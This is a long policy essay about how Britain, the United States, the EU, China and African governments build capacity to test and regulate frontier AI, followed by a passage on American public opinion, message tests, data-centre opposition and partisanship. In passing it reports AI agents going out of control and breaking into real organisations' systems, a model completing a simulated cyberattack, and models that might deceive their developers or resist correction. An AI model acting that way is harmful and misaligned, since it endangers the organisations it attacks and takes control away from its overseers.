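A government that wants to know how dangerous an AI model is can accept the developer's word or test the model itself. Britain and the United States each announced a body to test models in November 2023, and the European Commission created its AI Office two months later. By November 2026, the British body was expanding, the American one had stopped publishing its findings, and the Commission had gained the power to fine developers.

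### The parts of state capacity

In 2015 the policy scholars Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett proposed dividing policy capacity, the skills and resources a government needs to make policy and carry it out, into three kinds. Analytical capacity is the ability to work out what is happening and which responses might succeed. Operational capacity is the ability to organise people and money to deliver a response. Political capacity is the ability to win and keep the support a policy needs. Each kind exists in individuals, organisations and the political system as a whole, which gives nine types.

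A government can have a few brilliant AI testers and still have very little analytical capacity. One person has this capacity if they know how to probe an AI model, but an agency has it only if it employs several such people and gives them computers and access to the models. A country has it if its universities train testers and its laws make companies disclose what they know.

A simpler division of state capacity over AI has three parts: knowledge, staff and money, and legal powers. Knowledge is close to analytical capacity, and staff and money are close to operational capacity. The framework has no separate category for legal powers. A government needs political capacity to obtain them, and then staff who know how to use them.

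A government gains little by strengthening one part of its capacity while another is missing, as car safety shows. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. Without the power to set standards, the agency could only embarrass manufacturers, and it would have to rely on their own figures if it couldn't run tests.

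### Whether ability or attention comes first

Governments tend to take up problems they can address. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1979 that a difficulty counts as a problem only if people can do something about it. Officials have little time and want results, so they have good reason to choose problems this way. This preference helps explain why the first national AI strategies favoured familiar remedies such as research grants. If governments chose problems only on this basis, loss of control over AI could hardly have reached the agenda, because nobody had a remedy for it or even a good way to measure it.

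Taking up a problem, in turn, leads a government to build the means of dealing with it. British ministers took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023, when they had almost no means of examining the leading models. By July 2026 the institute they founded had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, gave it another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go out of control.

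The institute's work was probably only part of the reason for the new money. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the funding to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, and to flaws that AI had found in a programming language used by many websites. But a minister who wanted to respond to these events could fund an existing institute, whereas in 2023 a minister would have had to create one first, probably while public interest was already falling.

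The United States began at the same time with a similar body, and its capacity grew much less.

### Three institutions compared

The British and American bodies both began as AI safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new names present AI as a matter of national security in Britain and of technological leadership in the United States.

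The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission and has a law to enforce, whereas the other two bodies mainly test models and give advice.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | November 2023 | Announced in November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British institute's staff | More than 125 in 2025, covering all of the Commission's work on AI |
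| Money | About £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | A share of the Commission's own budget |
| Access to models | Agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | The Commission can demand it |
| Powers over companies | None | None | The Commission can order changes, restrict a model and impose fines |

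The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the funding. Both are roughly right. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at £66 million a year, or a little under $90 million. That is nearly nine times the American centre's regular $10 million, and about six times the $15 million it has with the first half of the loan.

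The American centre also lost leaders quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the head of the centre's parent office then became acting director. The centre still employed some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making its models follow human intentions. In Wu, Ramesh and Howlett's terms, the centre had strong individual capacity in a weak organisation.

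Members of both parties in Congress wanted to strengthen the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. A House rule on spending kept the committee from authorising more. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it needed more resources and said the government struggled to recruit testers who could earn far more in private companies.

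By November a White House office had informally asked the centre's officials to report to it. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it more money. Both could happen, since a larger budget would not protect the centre from political pressure. A law establishing the centre would give it some protection, because the administration could no longer abolish it or change its duties without Congress.

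### How a test makes a hidden danger visible

In April 2026 the British institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a simulated company network, the model sometimes completed a long attack from beginning to end, which no earlier model had done in that test. No staff were defending the network, so the result did not show how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

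The evaluation made part of a hidden danger visible without any real company suffering an attack. Critics had long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products, so it mattered that a public body with nothing to sell had checked the claim. Ministers value this kind of independence. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praising the institute's earlier report on AI trends for offering "evidence, not speculation".

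The American centre's work was less visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Officials may still learn a great deal from unpublished tests, which can keep the danger on the governmental agenda, but the public learns nothing from them and legislators can't use them to argue for a larger budget.

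Even a well-funded institute sees only what developers agree to show it. Neither the British nor the American body can force a company to hand over a model, and developers can limit the access they give to private evaluators or stop working with them. The British government's new biosecurity programme also depends on developers. It will spend £165 million of public money, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model access and usage credits. The companies presumably set the value of these credits themselves, and the programme would have trouble replacing the credits if relations worsened.

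Testers also need better methods. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only whether an AI agent had produced the right final result, such as a correctly booked flight. But an agent might book the right flight and still send the customer's passport details to the wrong firm. To catch such mistakes, evaluators have to examine every step the agent took, which is slow for a small staff.

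The available tests affect which dangers get attention. A tester can tell whether a simulated cyberattack succeeded, but it is much harder to tell whether a model would resist correction in some future situation. We should therefore expect governments to learn about AI's skill at hacking sooner than about loss of control, even if loss of control is the greater danger. The main American policy of 2026 fits this expectation.

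### Executive Order 14409

The release of Mythos in April divided the Trump administration between officials who worried about cyberattacks and those who opposed regulation. In late May, Trump was about to sign an order on frontier models when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks pressed him to drop it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to obstruct the country's lead over China, but on 2 June he signed a very similar order. The main reported change from earlier drafts was to cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30 (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026).

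The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop secret tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
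3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order says that the process does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The process therefore adds to the government's knowledge but gives it almost no new power over developers. The tests also cover only cyberattacks, so a model that was poor at hacking but likely to deceive its developers would not become a covered model.

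The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the secret threshold and decides which models cross it. Nobody outside the agencies could notice an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards. These centres have secure buildings and experienced staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The federation accepts that this would cost more and take longer.

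The order may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Seeing this happen to a competitor gives a company reason to cooperate. But export controls long predate concern about frontier models, and testing seems to have had little influence on the decision to use them. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model a few days earlier, while the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Within the government, different people held the knowledge and the legal power.

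### Laws that bind developers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

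The EU's powers also cover loss of control. Developers can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code lists four systemic risks that they must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A developer that refuses is still bound by the law but must show another way that it complies.

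Legal power does not guarantee enforcement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round survey of 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists, carried out in mid-2024. They largely agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on the rules' technical details or scope. The researchers had invited 203 people, and hardly anyone from industry replied, so the agreement may not extend to the companies that have to follow the rules. The conclusion is still plausible, because a company with hundreds of specialists may know its model far better than the few officials who have to judge whether its risk assessment is adequate.

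In the United States, only the states had passed laws specifically on the safety of frontier models. Bills had proposed a federal AI department, but The Standard (2026) notes that none had become law. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine would be 0.015% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so the duty to publish may influence its behaviour more than the fine does.

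Illinois legislators took up the oversight of AI developers in SB 315, and California passed laws on AI auditors. Outside auditors can give a state skills it cannot afford to hire. But the audited company usually pays the auditor and can choose a more lenient one next time. A draft federal bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan is meant to address this by having the American testing centre license auditors. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

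### Whether states may regulate

Many opponents of state AI laws agree that government should have some role, but think the states are the wrong level of government to act. The dispute is therefore about legitimacy, as it was when the European Union took up overweight as a policy issue.

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws for years. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The June 2026 order builds on the December one, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress must pass a law that overrides it, or a court must find that it conflicts with existing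 federal law or the Constitution.

Frazier objects to state AI laws on democratic grounds. The leading developers will usually build one version of a model for the whole country, so a California law affects people in Texas and Ohio who cannot vote there. He describes this as subjecting 300 million Americans to "laws enacted without their consent". In his view, the Constitution leaves questions of national importance to Congress.

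This argument is strongest against rules that change the product, such as a ban on releasing certain models, and weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mostly require disclosure. A Texan loses little when a developer files a report in California, and may benefit from reading what it publishes. Many state laws on other products also have national effects, and federal law has sometimes allowed them. Since 1967, for example, Congress has let California seek permission to set stricter car emission limits than the rest of the country.

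Consent is also an argument against federal preemption. Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, and a federal law that blocked it without replacing it would override their choice. An argument about jurisdiction can be a form of what Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. If states may not act and Congress does not, there is no rule, and nobody has had to argue openly that the danger doesn't require one.

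The dispute has affected state capacity too. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have authorised $100 million for the testing centre, but it also limited state laws more than most Democrats would accept. According to Transformer, this all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress. The two sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately, including the version with $20 million. Members disagreed over who should regulate, although they mostly agreed that the centre needed more money.

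### China

The Chinese government can already require companies to get approval before they release some generative AI services, a power that Trump's order rules out. Under rules from August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators have approved several hundred services in this way.

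Most of this capacity exists to control speech. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to ask a model at least 1,000 questions, drawn from a larger bank, and to get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The first risks it lists include content that undermines the state or socialist values. Officials skilled at these checks would not necessarily know how to test whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its developers' control. But they already have a routine for stopping a release, and they could extend it to other dangers if the leadership wanted.

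Loss of control has appeared in official Chinese documents. A non-binding framework for AI safety published in September 2024 mentions the possibility that AI might escape human control, and a second version published a year later, also non-binding, discusses it in more detail.

The political scientist Wang Shaoguang described six ways an issue can reach the Chinese government's agenda, including decisions taken behind closed doors, advice from trusted insiders and pressure from the public. He thought public pressure was becoming more important, but an adviser with access to leaders can still raise a remote danger without any public campaign. Visible public concern is therefore less necessary than under an elected government. Policy made this way is also fragile, because leaders can change their minds without explaining themselves to voters or courts, and outsiders have little evidence of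 how strictly officials apply the rules.

### African governments

Governments with less money face a different choice. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and public statements about AI from ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union. They rated how strongly each document stressed development and how much attention it gave to safety, which included ethics, data protection and other matters of governance.

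All fourteen strategies put a high emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan rated the emphasis on safety high in Nigeria's and Morocco's strategies and low in those of six countries, including Egypt and Senegal. The risks governments discussed were usually disinformation, biased systems, data privacy, cybersecurity or lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found very little about what they call structural risks, which include a few companies or states gaining too much power and advanced systems pursuing aims that harm people.

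Leaders' statements did not always match their governments' strategies. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly high on safety but its leaders' statements scored low, perhaps because specialists write strategies while politicians choose what to tell the public. Neither strategies nor statements are good evidence of what a government does, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often describe more than a state can carry out. They left out some statements because of translation problems, and they do not report having a second person check their ratings.

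One explanation is that these governments have more urgent uses for their money. Iluobe and Selvan quote the businessman Tony Elumelu, who thinks Africa should not discuss AI while many people lack electricity. They partly agree, but point out that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already do harm, so safety is not only a concern for later. They also note that familiar risks have identifiable victims and fit existing rules, which is another case of governments preferring problems they know how to handle.

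African governments may also give catastrophic risk little attention because they reasonably judge that they have little influence over it. Almost nobody develops frontier models in Africa, so no African government could inspect one before release. A health ministry would almost certainly save more lives by spending its last million dollars on vaccines than on testing American AI models. But other governments are meanwhile writing the rules and designing safety tests, which may work poorly in African languages and conditions. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

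### Whether agencies enlarge the problems they treat

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek larger budgets because their pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with the budget, and that legislators find this hard to resist because the agency usually knows far more about its work than they do. His argument gives a reason to be suspicious of the growth of testing bodies. A testing institute chooses its own tests, and it has more to gain from reporting that a model can break into a network than from reporting that it cannot. On this view, the British institute's growing budget shows only that alarming findings attract funding.

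The American centre is a counterexample. Its officials had the same motive and examined models from many of the same companies, yet its regular budget stayed at $10 million for three years while the models improved enormously. Testers may still exaggerate, but raising alarm is evidently not enough to secure more money, and politicians can easily refuse to provide it.

Testers also have reasons to understate a danger. An institute that relies on voluntary access may hesitate to offend the companies that provide it, and the administration can silence a centre that reports to the White House. Industry, as well as officials, has asked for bigger budgets. OpenAI urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and techUK, which represents technology companies, asked for more funding for the British institute. A company may want better tests, but it may also prefer a well-funded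 advisory body over a regulator that can fine it.

Niskanen's objection is a good reason to make an agency's work easy to check. The British institute publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other researchers can repeat many kinds of test if a developer gives them the model. An agency could announce before a test what result would count as worrying, which would make it harder for it to find something alarming in every model. Legislators could ask the agency to predict how next year's models will score, and they could compare the prediction with the results before voting on its next budget.

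## 2025 to mid-2026: what the public worried about

By the first half of 2026, about three in four Americans told pollsters they wanted more regulation of AI, but hardly any named AI as the country's most important problem.

### Concern and priority in the polls

Most of the rise in Americans' concern about AI happened between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. According to Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52% in that year, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. The share who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

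Pew Research Center (2026) published the exact wording and sample for the latest of these surveys. Pew also asked about the speed of AI and about trust in government, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers. YouGov (2026) asked whether people wanted more regulation. Fox News asked how urgent regulation was, in a poll described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) is the best measure of salience because interviewers asked people to name a problem themselves instead of offering them a list.

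| Question | Pollster, sample and date (2026) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How does the increased use of AI in daily life make you feel? | Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| How fast is AI advancing? | Gottfried and colleagues, 5,119 adults, 17–23 February | 63% too quickly, 19% at about the right pace, 2% too slowly |
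| How confident are you in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | Gottfried and colleagues, same survey | 67% have little or no confidence |
| Should AI be more regulated? | YouGov, 1,099 adult citizens, 31 March–2 April | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more |
| How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | Balara, registered voters, published 28 May | 40% extremely urgent, 37% very urgent |
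| What is the most important problem facing the country? | Gallup, 1,001 adults, 1–15 June | 26% the government or poor leadership, 14% the cost of living, under 0.5% computers or technology |

Gallup had no separate category for AI. The nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, never exceeded 1% in the seven monthly polls from December 2025 to June 2026. In June, about five people at most gave an answer in that category. Some concern about AI may have been counted in other categories. A person who feared losing a job to AI could appear under unemployment (3%), and one who blamed data centres for a high electricity bill could appear under the cost of living.

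Governments can act on a subject even when its public salience is low. Only 1% of respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change in June, and fewer than 0.5% named diseases. But the United States already had large agencies working on both, with laws and budgets that survive periods of public indifference, whereas for AI it had the small testing centre at the Commerce Department.

AI can stay low on the agenda even when a large majority supports regulating it. One reason is that agreeing is easy, since respondents to the Fox News question could call AI regulation extremely urgent without saying what Congress should postpone to make room for it.

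People in the majority also want different things. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure. People with that worry may want a privacy law, while others may want age limits on chatbots or licences for frontier models. No single bill would satisfy them all, even though they can all tell YouGov that AI should be much more regulated.

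Distrust of government further weakens demand for regulation. If we treat the YouGov and Pew samples as one population, 75% wanted more regulation and 67% doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively, so at least 42% (75 + 67 − 100) held both views. Voters who expect regulation to fail have little reason to reward a candidate who promises it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted the government more were also more likely to support restrictions on AI. Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI have grown since 2024, when 62% had little or no confidence in it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the parties have switched places. The likeliest reason is that a Republican became president in between.

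These attitudes affect votes only weakly. If 1% of voters in a district of 100,000 choose a candidate on AI alone, and they favour regulation by three to one, the candidate who supports regulation gains a margin of 500 votes from them. But if 14% choose on the cost of living, a rival who wins that group by 52% to 48% gains a margin of 560 votes, which cancels the advantage.

### Testing messages about AI risk

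People who want government to act on catastrophic risk have tried to find out what would make AI a higher priority for the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* combines a message test with an earlier poll, from June 2025, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but when asked directly about AI, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% of people also say they worry about losing control of AI, so on simple questions about concern, about as many people worry about the catastrophic danger as about the nearer ones.

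For the message test, the researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times on average. A message's score depends on how much more often people chose it as most likely than as least likely to make them act. If people had chosen at random, each message would have been picked as most likely a quarter of the times it appeared, and as least likely equally often.

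Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes. Scores for the three messages about children varied least, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording.

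Weapons ranked in the middle, above existential risk. A biological attack could also be a catastrophe, and none had happened with AI's help either. But people can picture such an attack, and they know that governments already try to prevent one. This suggests that existential risk scored badly because it was abstract, and that the size or remoteness of the disaster mattered less.

The researchers explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes large, and they pay more attention to things they can relate to themselves. They acknowledge that they have not tested these ideas on AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to be an exception, because it affected public opinion although no such war had happened. The researchers respond that viewers already knew pictures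 of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. AI has no equivalent, though a film or an incident could supply one.

Internet searches followed the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the expert statement of May 2023. In August 2025, news spread of a lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself. Searches about AI and suicide then rose steeply, as did searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero.

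### Limits of the message test

The test recorded what people said would move them, and nobody had to sign or send anything. It also measured only relative strength, so the best of the 18 messages would get a high score even if none of them would persuade anyone to act. The researchers' focus groups give another reason for caution about the top theme, because participants cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk with politics.

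Three messages are too few to represent a whole theme. The average for mental health would have been zero, rather than well below it, without one very low-scoring message about a person who used AI as a therapist and began to doubt reality. A better message about existential risk might likewise have raised that theme's position, although it ranked far down.

The researchers work for two organisations concerned with AI's effects on society and for a campaign agency, and they argue in the same paper for the strategy that the test supports. The fieldwork also took place in October 2025, months before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Those incidents gave people something concrete to connect with loss of control, and the test cannot show how people would respond to messages that mentioned them.

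The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about extinction raised people's estimates of that danger. A message can make people think a catastrophe is more likely without making them want to write to a legislator.

### Whether nearer harms lead to broader laws

Jobs and children may move people most, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends that advocates worried about catastrophe campaign on those subjects instead. It predicts that pressure over chatbots and suicide, for example, will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use these measures to address larger dangers. The paper compares this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security became parts of a single environmental agenda.

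The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent, since it began with rules for particular uses of AI and lawmakers added rules on systemic risk later. The strategy could also bring organised supporters to a policy area that has few. The five-country poll identified two groups, totalling about 51 million people, who were worried about some aspect of AI and unusually likely to vote, protest or sign petitions. The researchers chose these groups from twenty partly because of those habits, so the poll doesn't show that people who worry about AI are generally more willing to act.

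The opposite danger is that the public loses interest once a law passes, which would close the policy window. The researchers mention age restrictions, parental controls and symbolic bans as measures that could satisfy people without giving government any new ability to examine AI systems. In October 2025, for example, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. These rules are sensible for the harm they address, but they would not help officials find out whether a model could deceive its developer.

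Whether a child-safety law also addresses loss of control depends on what it requires. A duty to test a model before release can cover loss of control as well as harm to children if testers are free to look for both, but a duty to check users' ages cannot. Advocates who campaign on children's safety have some influence over which kind of duty ends up in the bill, but parents' groups and companies will also be involved, and both may prefer the narrower one.

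### The fight over data centres

The closest thing to a mass movement over AI was residents' opposition to data centres. They objected to noise, water use and the loss of farmland, and increasingly to the prospect of higher electricity bills. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city.

Local opponents at first fought individual planning applications. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in American data centre projects that local opposition had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in roughly the next three months. The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project in August 2025, after crowded public meetings about water and power.

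The issue reached state elections that November. In Georgia, where electricity prices had risen sharply, Democrats defeated two Republican members of the commission that regulates them. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship after promising to make the industry pay its share of power costs. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, called for a moratorium on new data centres, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local governments refuse them. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the costs its data centres created.

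By then, concern was national. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* describes an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which Americans opposed having data centres nearby. According to the Miami Herald, more of the 1,330 adult citizens surveyed expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs than a good one.

Data centres clearly pass all three tests. People can see and hear the buildings and read their electricity bills, councils can refuse permission, and they already make decisions about land use routinely. The campaign also connected AI to the cost of living, which ranks near the top of Gallup's list, while AI hardly appears on it. Residents may have blamed data centres for too much of the increase in their bills, since ageing power lines, storms and fuel prices also raise them.

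Such opposition does little directly to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that loses a vote in Tucson can build elsewhere, and one that pays for its own electricity removes a major grievance without changing how it tests its models. A national moratorium, by contrast, would limit the growth of computing power, and Sanders argued that it would give democracy time to catch up with AI. But a coalition that formed over electricity prices could dissolve if prices fell.

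### How a new issue becomes partisan

Sanders and DeSantis could agree on data centres partly because neither party was yet identified with the issue. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how long such agreement lasts. They surveyed state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four disputes over state laws on AI.

The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 in 44 states replied. Given two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the one that these risks were easy to address. Overall, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

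Democrats and Republicans divided over how to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight. They were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support giving government more expertise and capacity in AI. State capacity was therefore the most likely of the three tests to divide legislators by party.

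The case studies show the same agreement breaking down, or surviving, in actual votes.

| Law | How supporters described the problem | What the law required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that predicts whether defendants are safe to release before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Public access to documents about the software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and openness | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Both parties in favour |
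| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Racial bias in hiring | Reporting applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Discrimination against protected groups | Insurers test their own systems and report | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several risks, including discrimination | A pause on purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

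Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue falls under. The Idaho bill's sponsor, a Republican, dropped a requirement to prove that the software was free of bias and argued that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. Supporters also avoided an old party dispute about crime by treating facial recognition as an issue for schools as well as policing. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of a more favourable policy field "subsystem shopping".

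Organised interests sometimes want regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail payments, was the main force behind the Idaho bill. Those companies lose business if software helps judges release more people without bail.

The evidence is limited because only about 2% of legislators answered the survey, none of them from California or Texas, and it predates ChatGPT. The researchers also studied only laws that passed, so they could not observe bills that partisanship had blocked. Their account still helps explain why SB 53 ended up as a disclosure law. In Idaho and Illinois, transparency was the remedy both parties could accept. But Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats see a weak rule as a first step and Republicans see it as a way to prevent further regulation.

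### What news outlets emphasised

Americans on the left and right were also reading about different dangers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to classify the harms described in English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles, 37% of American articles and 25% of Israeli articles. Australian and British outlets gave more attention than American ones to deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

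In the United States, 36% of articles in right-leaning outlets discussed discrimination or toxic content, compared with 25% in left-leaning ones, but the outlets focused on different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained about chatbots that favoured liberal newspapers and about an image generator that portrayed the country's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. This fits the case studies, in which bias was the definition most likely to split a legislature.

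Coverage of extinction risk divided less clearly along political lines. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a larger analysis covering 27 countries, found existential risks in about 7% of articles that described any harm. The share was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned these risks most, at about 9%, and African outlets least.

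The difference between left and right is too small to rely on. The AI model often put harms in different categories than human readers did, and the researchers could collect only articles without paywalls. In the six-country study, right-leaning outlets supplied fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles. It is safer to conclude that neither side of the press had made extinction a signature issue by late 2024. That left room for a bipartisan coalition but gave neither party a strong reason to adopt the issue.

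### What the campaign money was for

AI companies began spending heavily on elections before either party had settled its position. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* notes that several super PACs appeared in 2025 to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI, following the example of the cryptocurrency industry. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

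The largest of the AI industry's political committees, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a single, light set of national rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections.

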